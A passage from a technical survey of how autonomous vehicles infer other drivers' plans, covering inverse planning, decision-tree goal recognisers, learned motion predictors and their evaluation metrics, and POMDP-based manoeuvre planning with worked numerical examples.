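| Roundabout | 8.5 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Gap in a queue | 10.8 | 12.8 | 16.8 |

IGP2 also completed all 20 routes through two simulated towns, in much less time than the version that always waited.

These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated drivers chose from the same manoeuvres that IGP2's planner uses, and a simulated detector assigned 90 per cent probability to each car's true current manoeuvre. As with Hamlet and Crane's stop-sign tests, a good score shows that the method works if drivers behave as the model assumes.

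### Inferring an obstacle from another car's odd movement

The fourth scene can look the same as a dangerous one. A car that stops and leaves a gap may be letting the observing vehicle in, or its driver may want to turn and be waiting for an oncoming car that the observing vehicle can't see. IGP2 would treat the wait as evidence against turning, because its planner doesn't include the hidden car and so a turning driver would have no reason to wait.

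Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, extend IGP2 to infer the driver's goal g and the hidden object z together:

```
P(g, z | movement) ∝ exp( β × [best cost(g, z) − observed cost(g, z)] ) × P(g) × P(z)
```

Here the observed cost is that of the path so far plus the best route onwards. The planner imagines the road both with and without the hidden car. For example, suppose 90 per cent of drivers at this spot want to turn and 10 per cent stop to let others in, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden oncoming car. Waiting costs a turning driver 3 units if the road is clear and nothing extra otherwise. With these invented numbers and β at 1, the belief after the car stops is:

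| | Hidden car | No hidden car |
|---|---|---|
| Driver wants to turn | 39% | 18% |
| Driver is letting the vehicle in | 4% | 39% |

The probability of a hidden car has risen from 10 to 43 per cent, although no sensor has detected one. A version without hidden objects would assign a 69 per cent probability to the driver letting the vehicle in. The joint version assigns this 43 per cent, and most of the remaining probability goes to the case where pulling out could cause a crash.

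Hanna and colleagues tested four simulated scenes, each with one observed car, two possible goals and one hidden object: a pedestrian crossing in front of the observed car, a stopped car that the observed car steers around, an oncoming car behind a building, and a stopped car around a corner. The hidden object had a prior probability of 0.1, and its inferred probability, averaged over 20 repetitions, rose in every scene. The version that inferred only goals gave the true goal a lower probability than the version that inferred both goals and hidden objects, and in the last scene it inferred the wrong goal.

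In the main driving tests, the observing vehicle could never see the hidden object. The joint method completed more runs without a collision than either the goal-only version or a version that acted only on the most probable explanation. In a second set of tests, run in the three scenes that allowed it, the object came into view as the vehicle approached. The joint method avoided every collision in these tests. The goal-only version still had some, partly because the planner revised its decisions only once a second.

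When the researchers removed the hidden object from two of the scenes, the estimated probability that it was there rose at first, then returned to the prior as the other car's goal became clear. The estimate didn't fall below the prior, because a driver who is turning off anyway gives no information about whether the road ahead is clear.

If several cars are visible, the vehicle can use its belief about the hidden object after watching one car as the prior for the next. However, it has to know where an object could be hidden. Hanna and colleagues gave their program these locations and left finding them to future work.

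### The number of plans, and faster substitutes

For each car, the method makes two plans for every combination of goal and hidden-object arrangement. Eight cars with four possible goals each require 64 plans per update. If three places may or may not hide a car, there are eight arrangements, and the total rises to 512. IGP2 also repeats the calculation for each manoeuvre that a car might currently be making. The plans don't depend on one another, so parallel hardware can reduce the delay, but not the total work.

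In *GRIT*, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) keep Bayes' rule but learn the likelihoods from recordings instead of using a planner. They use a decision tree for each goal at each site. Each tree is a short series of checks of features such as the car's speed, the distance to oncoming traffic and whether the car is in the correct lane for the goal. Each endpoint stores a likelihood.

For example, suppose 200 recorded cars took an exit and 800 didn't, and that 60 of the first group and 40 of the second reached the same endpoint. Those rates are 60/200, or 0.30, and 40/800, or 0.05, which give a likelihood of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 0.86. The raw share, 60 out of 100, already reflects how rare exits are, so using it in Bayes' rule would count that rarity twice, because the prior also includes it.

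Brewitt and colleagues tested GRIT and IGP2 on drone recordings of real traffic at three German junctions and a roundabout (the inD and rounD datasets). IGP2 was less accurate than GRIT and was the only method too slow to run in real time. It was less accurate partly because its planner sometimes found no route to the driver's actual goal, and IGP2 then gave that goal zero probability. This happened in about 1 per cent of samples at one junction and at the roundabout, 7 per cent at the second junction and 10 per cent at the third. A neural network was the most accurate method overall, but GRIT was about as accurate at two of the four sites and only slightly less accurate at the others.

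Because the trees are small, Brewitt and colleagues could also use an automatic solver to prove or disprove statements such as "if the car is in the correct lane for this goal, the goal's probability is above a certain threshold". If the statement is false, the solver produces a counterexample. A proof guarantees only the program's output, so the driver may still do something else.

GRIT needs new trees for each site and assumes that the vehicle can see all nearby traffic. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) presents a successor, OGRIT, that removes both restrictions. It learns one tree for each type of goal, such as "exit left", so the same tree works at many junctions. A tree can use an oncoming car's speed only after checking that the vehicle can see the area where such a car would be. The tests used recorded traffic at 11 sites, with blind spots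 calculated from the positions of buildings and other vehicles. Hanna and colleagues try to infer what a blind spot contains, whereas OGRIT treats it as missing information, which is faster but gives up that benefit of planning.

### Drivers who are lost, distracted or changing their minds

Inverse planning assumes that drivers act roughly rationally. The usual defence is that the exponential formula describes noisy rationality, in which drivers make mistakes but large mistakes are less likely than small ones. How much less likely depends on β. In the exit example with equal priors, the probability of an exit is 71 per cent when β is 0.5, 86 per cent when it is 1, and over 99 per cent when it is 3. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption more explicit, in a model built for planning problems instead of traffic. The observer in this model gives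 short paths more weight if it believes the agent is rational, and gives all paths equal weight if it doesn't.

The planner can mistake distraction for a sign of the driver's goal. If a driver slows down while reading a message, the planner counts the slowing as evidence for an exit. This is because slowing down delays a trip to any distant destination, while an exiting driver would have to slow down soon anyway. Lowering β weakens both this false evidence and true evidence by the same factor.

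Being lost often doesn't harm the prediction. If a driver wrongly believes that the next exit leads to the airport, IGP2 only has to predict that the car will take the exit, which the driver will approach quite rationally. A driver who notices the right exit too late is more dangerous. Suppose a car stays in the middle lane until cutting across to the exit would score 10 units worse than moving over in good time. With β at 1, the likelihood of an exit is then e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and if the planner finds no route, it is zero. Just before the driver swerves, the method is therefore most confident that the car will continue. A minimum probability for every goal, similar to the reserve that Murphy recommends for particle filters, would keep the method from ruling out the exit.

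A more principled solution is to plan from what the driver believes about the road. Ramírez and Geffner later extended their method to agents with incomplete information, but Hanna and colleagues point out that the observer must then work out what the agent believes. An observing vehicle can usually do this only by inferring the belief from the other car's motion, as Hamlet and Crane's program does.

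Albrecht and colleagues tested some irrational behaviour. In modified versions of the roundabout and queue scenes, the other car slowed down as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerated and went straight on. A version of IGP2 that considered only the most probable goal and route collided in 2 to 3 per cent of runs. The full version, which also considered less probable ones, had no collisions, even though its model of the driver was wrong.

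A different error arises when a driver changes their mind, because IGP2 measures wasted effort from the first time it observed the car. In the exit example, the early movement wasted 0.2 units if the driver was exiting and 2.0 if continuing. Suppose the driver now gives up the exit and returns to the middle lane, which wastes nothing if the driver is continuing and 2.5 units if exiting. The totals are 2.7 for exiting and 2.0 for continuing, so with equal priors the probability of continuing is only 67 per cent. Counting only the return to the middle lane would give 92 per cent.

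*Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of limited memory. Its method assumes that the agent minimises a cost, but that the agent's goal can change at any time. The method keeps a moving window of recent observations, predicts the path from the start of the window, and adjusts the estimated goal to reduce the prediction error. The goal can be any point in space, so the method needs no list of candidates. It also estimates how the agent weighs different costs, since otherwise two different goals could explain the same path.

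Zhou and colleagues tested the windowed method on a quadrotor drone, not on cars. In simulation, the error jumped each time the goal changed and then fell quickly, while the same method without the window failed to recover. An update took about 60 milliseconds. In a flight with a real drone, it took 92 milliseconds, just under the 100 milliseconds between measurements, but the goal in that flight was fixed. When the goal changed too often, both versions performed poorly because there was too little time to collect evidence. A shorter window adapts faster but is more sensitive to noise, so a driver's wobble could look like a change of plan.

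### Learning how people drive to each goal

*WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) also generates routes to every goal, but learns them from recordings instead of assuming that they are efficient. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from recorded paths so that it can turn pure noise into a realistic path to a given destination. For each candidate goal, WoRD generates such paths and steers them towards the positions observed so far. If realistic paths to a goal fit those positions well, Bayes' rule raises that goal's probability. Each update starts from the previous paths, which saves most of the computation.

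The tests included real cars at three roundabouts from rounD and real pedestrians at four intersections from inD, always at a location left out of the network's training data. Roundabouts are difficult because cars heading for different exits follow the same curve for most of the way, so a good recogniser should remain uncertain. The table shows the share of moments at which each method ranked the true goal first, and the share at which it gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 92 per cent.

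| Method | Cars: true goal first | Cars: confidently wrong | Pedestrians: true goal first | Pedestrians: confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoRD | 71% | 14% | 66% | 17% |
| Neural network classifier | 63% | 48% | 57% | 51% |
| Particle filter | 63% | 25% | 54% | 29% |
| One Kalman filter per goal | 53% | 30% | 31% | 48% |

Accuracy alone can be misleading, since the classifier ranks the true goal first as often as the particle filter does but is confidently wrong nearly twice as often. WoRD is clearly better than the alternatives here, but a 14 per cent rate of confident mistakes on real cars is still high for a system that might pull out in front of them. Anschel and Keren didn't include IGP2 or GRIT, so the results don't show whether WoRD beats a planner on the same roundabouts.

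WoRD took 7 to 12 milliseconds per update for one agent on a data-centre graphics processor, several times as long as the Kalman or particle filters. Its network also receives only the agent's own path and the candidate goal, with no information about other traffic, so a car braking for a pedestrian appears only as a car on an unusual path. A planner can at least represent the pedestrian, which allowed Hanna and colleagues to infer that one was present.

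WoRD drops the assumption that drivers are efficient, but it still needs a complete list of goals. Anschel and Keren tested this in a simple simulation by removing the true goal from the list. The Kalman method ended every run by giving a wrong goal a probability of 100 per cent. WoRD gave a wrong goal a probability of at least 90 per cent in only 3 per cent of runs, but the wrong goal it ranked highest still had an average probability of 80 per cent.

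## Learned motion predictors

WoRD learns from recordings how people drive to each goal, but someone still has to list the goals. Most current motion predictors don't need the list either. A neural network takes in a map and the recent movement of nearby road users, and in a single pass it produces several possible future paths for each car and assigns a weight to each path. Nobody has to write a grammar or a planner, but the network may not represent the driver's plan in any form a person can read.

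### From tracks and a map to weighted paths

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a typical design from Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. The network has three kinds of input:

- the recent track of each road user, with its position, heading, speed and size over the last five seconds
- the road, as a collection of short line segments with a type and a direction
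- the state of each traffic light over the same period

An encoder turns each item into a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates that list using the other items. A mechanism called attention computes how strongly each item should influence each of the others. For example, a slow lorry ahead of a car might strongly affect the car's numbers, while a parked car behind it might have almost no effect. The encoder learns to compute these strengths by training on recorded traffic. The resulting lists do the same job as the context variables in Pynadath and Wellman's 1995 network, but the individual numbers don't represent named quantities.

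A decoder then produces K future paths for the car, where K is usually six in public tests. Many predictors treat these as a mixture of bell curves:

```
P(path y | scene) = Σₖ wₖ × N(y; path k, spread k)        w₁ + … + w_K = 1
```

Here wₖ is the weight of path k. The computing time doesn't depend on how many plans a driver might have, because the network doesn't go through them one at a time. In *MoCAR*, Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026) timed three recent predictors, including their own, at 36 to 127 milliseconds per scene on one graphics card.

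The network also starts from scratch each time it runs, whereas a filter carries its belief forward. The two main public benchmarks supply only a short history, one second in Waymo's and five seconds in Argoverse 2. A driver who gave up trying to pass ten seconds ago therefore produces the same input as one who never tried, unless the car's current speed or position still differs as a result.

### What is left of the plan

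Some predictors still represent a driver's plan as a goal point. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier systems such as TNT and DenseTNT first choose likely endpoints and then fill in a path to each. These goals are only a few seconds away. At 110 km/h a car covers about 180 metres in six seconds, so an exit two kilometres ahead can't be one of them.

The Motion Transformer (MTR, 2022) builds the endpoints into the decoder. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) explains that MTR uses a fixed set of statistically likely endpoints called "intention points". Each point starts a query that gathers information from the encoded scene. Because the points are the same in every scene, some can fall where no car could legally drive, so the 2025 model generates them from each scene instead. *LAMP* (2026) learns a set of reusable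 motion patterns from recorded paths and keeps only those that fit the lane layout.

Waymo's MotionLM (2023) treats driving more like text, dividing the future into short steps and choosing one small movement, or token, for each step from a fixed vocabulary. A pass on the left is a run of tokens that move the car left, forward and back to the right, and no single token represents the whole maneuver. In Pynadath and Wellman's grammar, the driver chooses Pass and the return to the lane follows from that choice, whereas any such commitment in MotionLM can exist only in the values the network computes internally.

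Newer designs have since replaced both. The model in Waymo's 2025 study keeps MotionLM's tokens but encodes the scene once for all the cars, instead of once per car. MoCAR describes each 1.5 seconds of movement with 24 continuous numbers instead of a fixed vocabulary. To separate its six futures, it uses six learned vectors with no assigned meaning instead of fixed endpoints.

An engineer can still recover some named manoeuvres by grouping the paths. If two of the six paths end on the slip road, with weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the predicted probability of exiting within the next few seconds is 30 per cent. But a driver who moves right to exit later and one who just wants the slower lane may follow the same path for six seconds, and the network's output, unlike the grammar's belief state, then has no entry that separates them. An engineer could correct the grammar's belief state directly, for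 example by lowering the prior for an exit that has closed. With a network, the engineer has to either change the input and rely on what training covered, or train the network again.

*Foresight in Motion* (2025) restores a little of this by adding a module that reasons about intention. In one experiment, the networks predicted 30 future positions, but during training the module also learned from the 30 after those. Training on the later positions made the weights on the predicted paths more reliable, which suggests that where a driver goes later contains information that ordinary training misses.

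### Scoring six guesses against one recorded future

Researchers test a predictor by comparing its paths with what the car did next in the recording. The usual scores are:

- **Minimum average displacement error (minADE):** the average distance between the recorded path and the closest predicted one.
- **Minimum final displacement error (minFDE):** the same distance at the last moment only.
- **Miss rate:** the share of cases in which no predicted path ends close enough. On Argoverse 2 the limit is 2 metres, according to *HiMAP* (2026). On Waymo's benchmark it depends on speed and time, and for a fast car after eight seconds it is 3 metres sideways and 6 metres along the road.
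- **Brier-minFDE:** minFDE plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the weight on the closest path.

The first three do not use the weights. Suppose two networks each predict six paths for a car in the right lane, and the car then takes an exit (the numbers are invented).

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the exit path | 3% | 70% |
| minFDE | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Miss? | no | no |
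| Brier-minFDE | 0.5 + 0.97² = 1.44 | 1.5 + 0.30² = 1.59 |
| Final error of the path with the highest weight | 20 m | 1.5 m |

Network A does better on both distance scores, although it gave the true manoeuvre a very low probability. It does better even on the score with the probability penalty, because that penalty can't exceed one, so one metre of accuracy counts as much as the difference between giving the exit a probability of zero and a probability of one. A planner that ignored every path with a probability below 5 per cent wouldn't prepare for the exit.

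If a network gives a manoeuvre a 3 per cent probability and the driver then makes it, that one scene can't prove the estimate wrong, since unlikely things do happen. A calibration test collects all the cases where the network gave a manoeuvre a 3 per cent probability and checks whether it happened in about 3 per cent of them. Waymo's main ranking score, mean average precision (mAP), measures whether correct predictions have higher scores than wrong ones, but not whether the scores are calibrated. Under the rules in Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, the scores need not even add up to one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated MoCAR's weights only for ranking and have not tested whether the weights are suitable for planning.

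The Argoverse 2 test results that Xu and colleagues collected show how much the weights affect a predictor's score. Errors are in metres, measured six seconds ahead, and the penalty is brier-minFDE minus minFDE.

| Predictor | Error of the path with the highest weight | Error of the closest of six | Penalty | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR (2022) | 4.39 | 1.44 | 0.54 | 15% |
| QCNet (2023) | 4.30 | 1.29 | 0.62 | 16% |
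| DeMo (2024) | 3.74 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 13% |
| DONUT (2025) | 4.06 | 1.16 | 0.63 | 14% |
| MoCAR (2026) | 4.08 | 1.17 | 0.66 | 13% |

The error of the closest path (minFDE) has fallen since 2022, though hardly at all since 2024. A vehicle that used only the path with the highest weight would have an error more than three times as large. A network that gave all six paths equal weight would have a penalty of (5/6)², or 0.69, and recent predictors do only slightly better. Their weights may still be well calibrated, because several similar paths may share the weight of one manoeuvre, but a low minFDE is very little evidence that the weights are useful.

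### Why the weights are unreliable

*Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training. Each recorded scene shows only one of several possible futures. If training moved every predicted path towards the recorded one, the paths would end up nearly identical. Engineers therefore use winner-take-all training, which moves only the closest path and raises only its weight.

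This keeps the paths apart, but Wu and colleagues show that it works much like K-means clustering, which divides data into K groups and represents each by its average. K-means tends to split one broad group into many. Predictors such as MTR first produce 64 paths and then keep about six. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers continue along the highway at many different speeds, and 30 per cent exit at much the same speed. Training might assign 60 paths to continuing, each with a probability of about 1.2 per cent, and four to exiting, each with 7.5 per cent. The six most probable paths are the four exits and two of the others. When their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100 per cent, the probability of an exit becomes 93 per cent instead of 30.

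Wu and colleagues propose two repairs that don't require retraining the network. One merges neighbouring paths and adds their weights, which in this example would restore the 70 and 30 per cent. The other recalculates the weights by sharing each recorded future among all the paths near it. On three existing predictors, the repairs gave smaller distance errors than keeping the paths with the highest weights.

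Zhou and colleagues change the training instead. Their ModeSeq network produces its paths one at a time, and each depends on those before it. Training rewards the earliest path that is close enough to the recording, even if a later one is closer, and lowers the scores of the rest. Compared with winner-take-all training of the same network, this slightly improved the ranking score and the miss rate on Waymo's data, which fell from 15.0 to 14.6 per cent, but slightly increased minFDE, from 1.15 to 1.19 metres.

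### Two merging cars

Most of these results are for predictions of one car at a time. Suppose car A on a slip road and car B on the highway are both two seconds from the point where their lanes merge. Each driver may keep going and arrive after two seconds, ease off and arrive after three, or brake and arrive after four. The next table uses invented numbers. Each cell shows the true probability of a pair of choices, then the probability from multiplying separate predictions for the two cars.

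| | B keeps going | B eases off | B brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps going | 0% → 16% | 20% → 12% | 20% → 12% |
| A eases off | 20% → 12% | 0% → 9% | 10% → 9% |
| A brakes | 20% → 12% | 10% → 9% | 0% → 9% |

The separate predictions are both correct: each driver keeps going with probability 40 per cent, eases off with 30 and brakes with 30. Each car's most probable path is to keep going, but the two cars would collide if both did so. Across the whole table, multiplying the separate probabilities gives 34 per cent to pairs of paths that reach the merge point at the same moment, although these drivers never do that. An observing vehicle behind them might therefore brake for an unlikely crash. Boyen and Koller's projection loses the same information about how the choices depend on each other, but here the vehicle may never have had the joint probabilities.

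A joint predictor gives each weight to a complete future for all the cars. Six joint futures can't cover every combination, whose number grows exponentially with the number of cars, so the network has to learn which combinations matter. Token-based predictors build the joint future step by step:

```
P(all moves at step t) = Π over cars m of  P(move of m at t | all cars' earlier moves, scene)
```

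Waymo's 2025 network predicts the motion of eight road users over 22 half-second steps. Within a step, it predicts each one's movement independently, so two drivers can both start towards the same merge point. At the next step, each driver's predicted movement depends on what the other has just done.

Predictors score much worse on joint prediction than on single-vehicle prediction. In Waymo's interaction challenge, a predictor has up to six attempts at the paths of two interacting road users over eight seconds, and both paths must be right in the same attempt. The 2025 winner, a version of ModeSeq, missed in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for the next-best entry that Zhou and colleagues list and 78 per cent for Waymo's simple baseline. On the single-vehicle benchmark, ModeSeq misses in about 12 per cent of cases. If errors for the two road users were independent at that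 rate, at least one would occur in about 23 per cent of cases. The rest of the gap probably arises because both paths must be right in the same attempt and because Waymo selected scenes with interesting behaviour. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there was no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

### Turns, unfamiliar data and irrelevant cars

Average scores hide the manoeuvres that a network predicts badly. Xu and colleagues separated out the 3,007 Argoverse 2 validation cases in which the car turned by at least 45 degrees, about an eighth of the total. QCNet, DONUT and MoCAR missed 28 to 36 per cent of these, compared with 12 or 13 per cent of the others. A miss means that none of the six predicted paths ended within 2 metres of the car's true final position, so assigning better probabilities to those paths wouldn't have helped. The plan grammar can't recognise a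 manoeuvre missing from its rules, but it can keep a small probability on a rare one that they include.

A good benchmark score may not carry over to another dataset. DeMo and MoCAR have the same miss rate on Argoverse 2. When Xu and colleagues ran both on the older Argoverse 1 data without further training, DeMo's miss rate was 25 per cent and MoCAR's was 11 per cent, even though the models were predicting only three seconds ahead instead of six.

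Networks can also respond to cars that are irrelevant to the prediction. Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *CausalAgents* (2022) by having people label the road users that could have influenced a driver in Waymo's recordings, then deleting the others. The networks' minADE changed by 25 to 38 per cent, though these deletions should hardly change an attentive human's prediction. Attention lets a network ignore irrelevant cars, but training rewards any pattern that improves predictions on the recordings, including coincidences.

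### What more data and computing buy

In Waymo's scaling study, Baniodeh and colleagues tested how far larger networks can reduce such errors. They trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million adjustable numbers (parameters), on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The training loss, which is lower when the network gives a higher probability to what happened, fell steadily as they used more computing. For ten times as much computing, the best choice was to make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

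The best networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing, which makes them easier to run in a car. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect they are smaller partly because most recorded driving is uneventful, so it takes a lot of data to cover less common behaviour. The loss also seemed to be approaching a floor, which could reflect the true unpredictability of drivers or result from overlapping examples and simplified sensor inputs.

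Taking more samples from a trained network helps capture rare manoeuvres, just as extra particles help a particle filter. In Waymo's tests, going from 8 sampled futures to 1,024 improved coverage, but with diminishing returns, and beyond a certain point a larger network was a better use of computing. The program still reduces the samples to six paths, which can eliminate a rare one.

To test whether better prediction leads to better driving, Baniodeh and colleagues trained each network a little further to drive a simulated vehicle along a route for 30 seconds, among recorded cars and simulated ones that could react. A run failed if the vehicle caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Networks trained with more computing failed less often.

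Several earlier studies had found that a network's scores on recordings did not predict how well it drove. *From Human Intention to Action Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also describes this gap, and mentions that many driving networks rely too heavily on their own vehicle's recorded state. These findings are compatible with Waymo's, because the earlier studies compared networks of different designs, while Waymo changed only the scale of one design. A better score is therefore fairly good evidence that a larger version of the same network will drive better, but much weaker evidence that one design is better than another. Two of Waymo's three failure conditions also measure similarity to the human driver, which is close to what the networks were trained for.

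### Looking for intentions inside the network

The network might represent a plan internally even if its output doesn't name one. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) used linear probes to look for readable features in three motion predictors. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that predicts a feature from the network's internal numbers. If it succeeds, the feature is easy to extract from those numbers.

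The probes tested for speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user, each divided into a few classes, such as "left", "straight" and "right" for direction. In one predictor, a probe identified the speed class correctly 94.5 per cent of the time on Waymo's data and 75.3 per cent on Argoverse 2.

Taş and Wagner then tested whether the network uses these features. They computed the typical difference between its internal numbers for slow and fast road users, and added a multiple of that difference to those numbers while the network was running. The predicted speeds changed almost in proportion. In one example, raising the speed also changed the predicted route through a turn so that it still followed the lanes. When they altered the test data to make cars' future speeds about half the real ones, the unmodified network missed 58 per cent of cases. Shifting the internal numbers towards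 "slow" by the right amount reduced this to 24 per cent.

These features can all be measured from a car's motion, and none is an intention. The labels also overlap. In the network's internal representation, the direction from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" is only 11 degrees from the direction from "slow" to "fast", so a successful probe doesn't show that the network represents agent type and speed separately. A test for plans would need cars that have moved identically so far but whose drivers later act differently, for example by exiting or passing. If a probe could distinguish those drivers better than the road layout alone, the network would have inferred something about their plans.

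### Predictors that reason in words

Some newer systems again describe the plan in words. *MiMo-Embodied* (Xiaomi Embodied Intelligence Team, 2025) connects a vision network to a language model so that it can answer questions about images and video of a road. Its training includes worked chains of reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The team reports leading results on 12 driving benchmarks, some of which cover the behaviour of other road users and the interactions between them.

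Such a model can use knowledge that a short track doesn't contain. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the road, from which a system could infer that a child may follow. It also describes a merge in which the vehicle reasons about whether the car alongside will yield, then decides whether to accelerate or wait.

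The main obstacle to using a language model is its slowness. Yu and colleagues call the conflict between slow deliberation and control within milliseconds fundamental and unresolved. If the model takes two seconds to explain why a driver will probably yield, a car closing at 10 m/s will be 20 metres nearer by the time it finishes. A fast predictor could handle the immediate motion while the language model works on less urgent questions, such as whether roadworks ahead will force everyone to merge.

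A sentence such as "the driver is preparing to exit" is easier to inspect than 24 unnamed numbers, but it isn't a belief state because it doesn't give probabilities for the alternatives. If the model also supplies probabilities, they would need the same calibration tests as the weights on a path. The explanation may also differ from whatever produced the prediction. An engineer could check for this by changing the part of the scene it cites, for example by removing the exit, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

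## Choosing a manoeuvre while the other driver's plan is uncertain

A belief about another driver's plan is useful only if it helps the vehicle decide what to do. Knowing the most probable plan is often not enough, because some mistakes are far worse than others and the vehicle can sometimes act in ways that make the other driver's plan clearer.

### A merge with three options

Suppose the observing vehicle is on a slip road and a car is approaching on the highway. Its driver plans either to yield or to keep going, and the vehicle's belief gives yielding a probability of 80 per cent. The vehicle has three options (the numbers are invented):

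- Go now. This costs nothing if the driver yields, but 100 units if the driver keeps going, for the hard braking and the risk of a crash.
- Wait for the next gap. This costs 10 units in lost time.
- Edge forward, watch the reply, and then go or wait. Edging costs 2 units. A driver who is yielding visibly eases off with probability 0.9, and one who is keeping going does so with probability 0.05.

| | Cost if the driver yields | Cost if the driver keeps going | Expected cost |
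|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Edge forward, then decide | 3 | 16.5 | 5.7 |

A vehicle that considered only the other driver's most probable plan would go, at an expected cost of 20. If it weighed both plans, it would wait, because waiting has an expected cost of only 10.

Edging forward is better still. If the other driver eases off, the probability that they will yield rises to 99 per cent and the vehicle goes. If they don't, it falls to 30 per cent and the vehicle waits. The benefit comes entirely from what the driver's reaction reveals. If drivers who plan to yield and drivers who don't were equally likely to ease off, the vehicle would learn nothing and would still have to wait, at a total cost of 12.

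The best option depends on the probability p that the driver will yield:

```
go:             100 − 100p
wait:           10
edge forward:   16.5 − 13.5p
```

Waiting is best when p is below 48 per cent, edging forward is best between 48 and about 97 per cent, and going is best above that.

*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) compares planning for the most likely intention with weighing all of them, in simulated intersections and merges with 100 random starting conditions each. Weighing all the intentions increased the vehicle's minimum distance from the other cars.

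### The merge as a POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes this kind of problem in general. It has seven parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the merge |
|---|---|---|
| S | possible states | positions and speeds, plus the other driver's hidden plan |
| A | actions | go, wait, edge forward |
| T | probability of each next state, given the state and action | how both cars move |
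| R | reward | the costs above, with a minus sign |
| O | possible observations | the car eases off, or it doesn't |
| Z | probability of each observation | 0.9 for a yielding driver, 0.05 for the other |
| γ | discount on later rewards | 1, because the merge is short |

The vehicle can't base its choice on the state, since part of it is hidden, so it uses the belief state b. The value of a belief is the best total reward the vehicle can expect from it:

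```
V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b updated with a and o) ]
```

The sum covers every observation o that might follow action a. Carrying this calculation two steps ahead gives the figure of 5.7 for edging forward. The computation grows quickly as the vehicle looks further ahead. With ten actions and ten distinguishable observations, there are 10¹⁰ possible sequences after five steps.

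Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and probably harder than the NP-complete problems. Planning takes only polynomial time if the whole state is visible, so the difficulty comes from the hidden part of the state. Even after unlimited preparation in advance, a vehicle most likely couldn't follow an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory on the road.

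According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, efficient algorithms probably can't guarantee even a policy within a constant factor of the best, and for some variants they certainly can't. Like the results for inference, these are worst-case results. Practical planners give up the guarantee.

### Searching a tree of sampled drivers

The usual practical method is Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible futures and spends most of its time on the promising ones. For a POMDP, the program repeats these steps, often a thousand times or more for each decision:

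1. Draw a complete hidden state from the belief, such as "this driver is aggressive and will keep going".
2. Simulate the traffic from that state, choosing an action for the vehicle at each step and recording what its sensors would show.
3. Add the total reward to the running average for each action along the way.

Simulations with the same actions and observations share a branch of the tree. Simulations of a driver who will yield and of one who will keep going therefore share a branch until the drivers behave differently, and until then the program has to choose one action for both. Edging forward scores well because the two drivers react differently to it. Their simulations then follow separate branches, and the program can choose a different action in each.

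At each point, the search tries the action with the highest value of

```
average reward so far + c × √( ln N / Nₐ )
```

where N is the number of visits to that point and Nₐ the number of times it has tried action a. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly.

Speeds and positions are continuous, so two simulations almost never produce exactly the same observation. If each simulation started its own branch, every branch would contain a single sampled driver, and the program would plan as if it knew that driver's plan. The search therefore limits the number of branches after an action to k × Nₐ^α, where Nₐ is the number of times it has tried that action. In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) use k = 4.5 and α = 0.1, so an action tried 1,000 times has about nine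 branches. Their program, POMCPOW, keeps a small weighted set of particles in each branch as an approximate belief.

A cheaper rule, called QMDP, first works out the value of each action as if the hidden state were known, then averages over the belief:

```
Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) × Q_known(s, a)
```

QMDP considers all the plans the other driver might have, but it assumes that the true plan will be revealed after one step, whatever the car does. Its choice would be optimal if that were true. Because of this assumption, it never accepts a less favourable manoeuvre in order to learn the other driver's plan.

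Suppose the vehicle has a fourth option in the merge, which is to pause briefly without moving. Pausing carries a penalty of 1 unit and reveals nothing about the other driver's plan, because it gives the driver nothing to react to. QMDP assumes that the plan will be known after the pause and that the vehicle will have to wait only if the driver is keeping going. It therefore gives pausing a penalty of 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 3 units, compared with 4 for edging forward by the same reasoning. A vehicle using QMDP pauses, then keeps pausing for the same reason until the gap has gone. The true penalty for pausing once and then acting optimally is 6.7 units, which is worse than edging forward at once.

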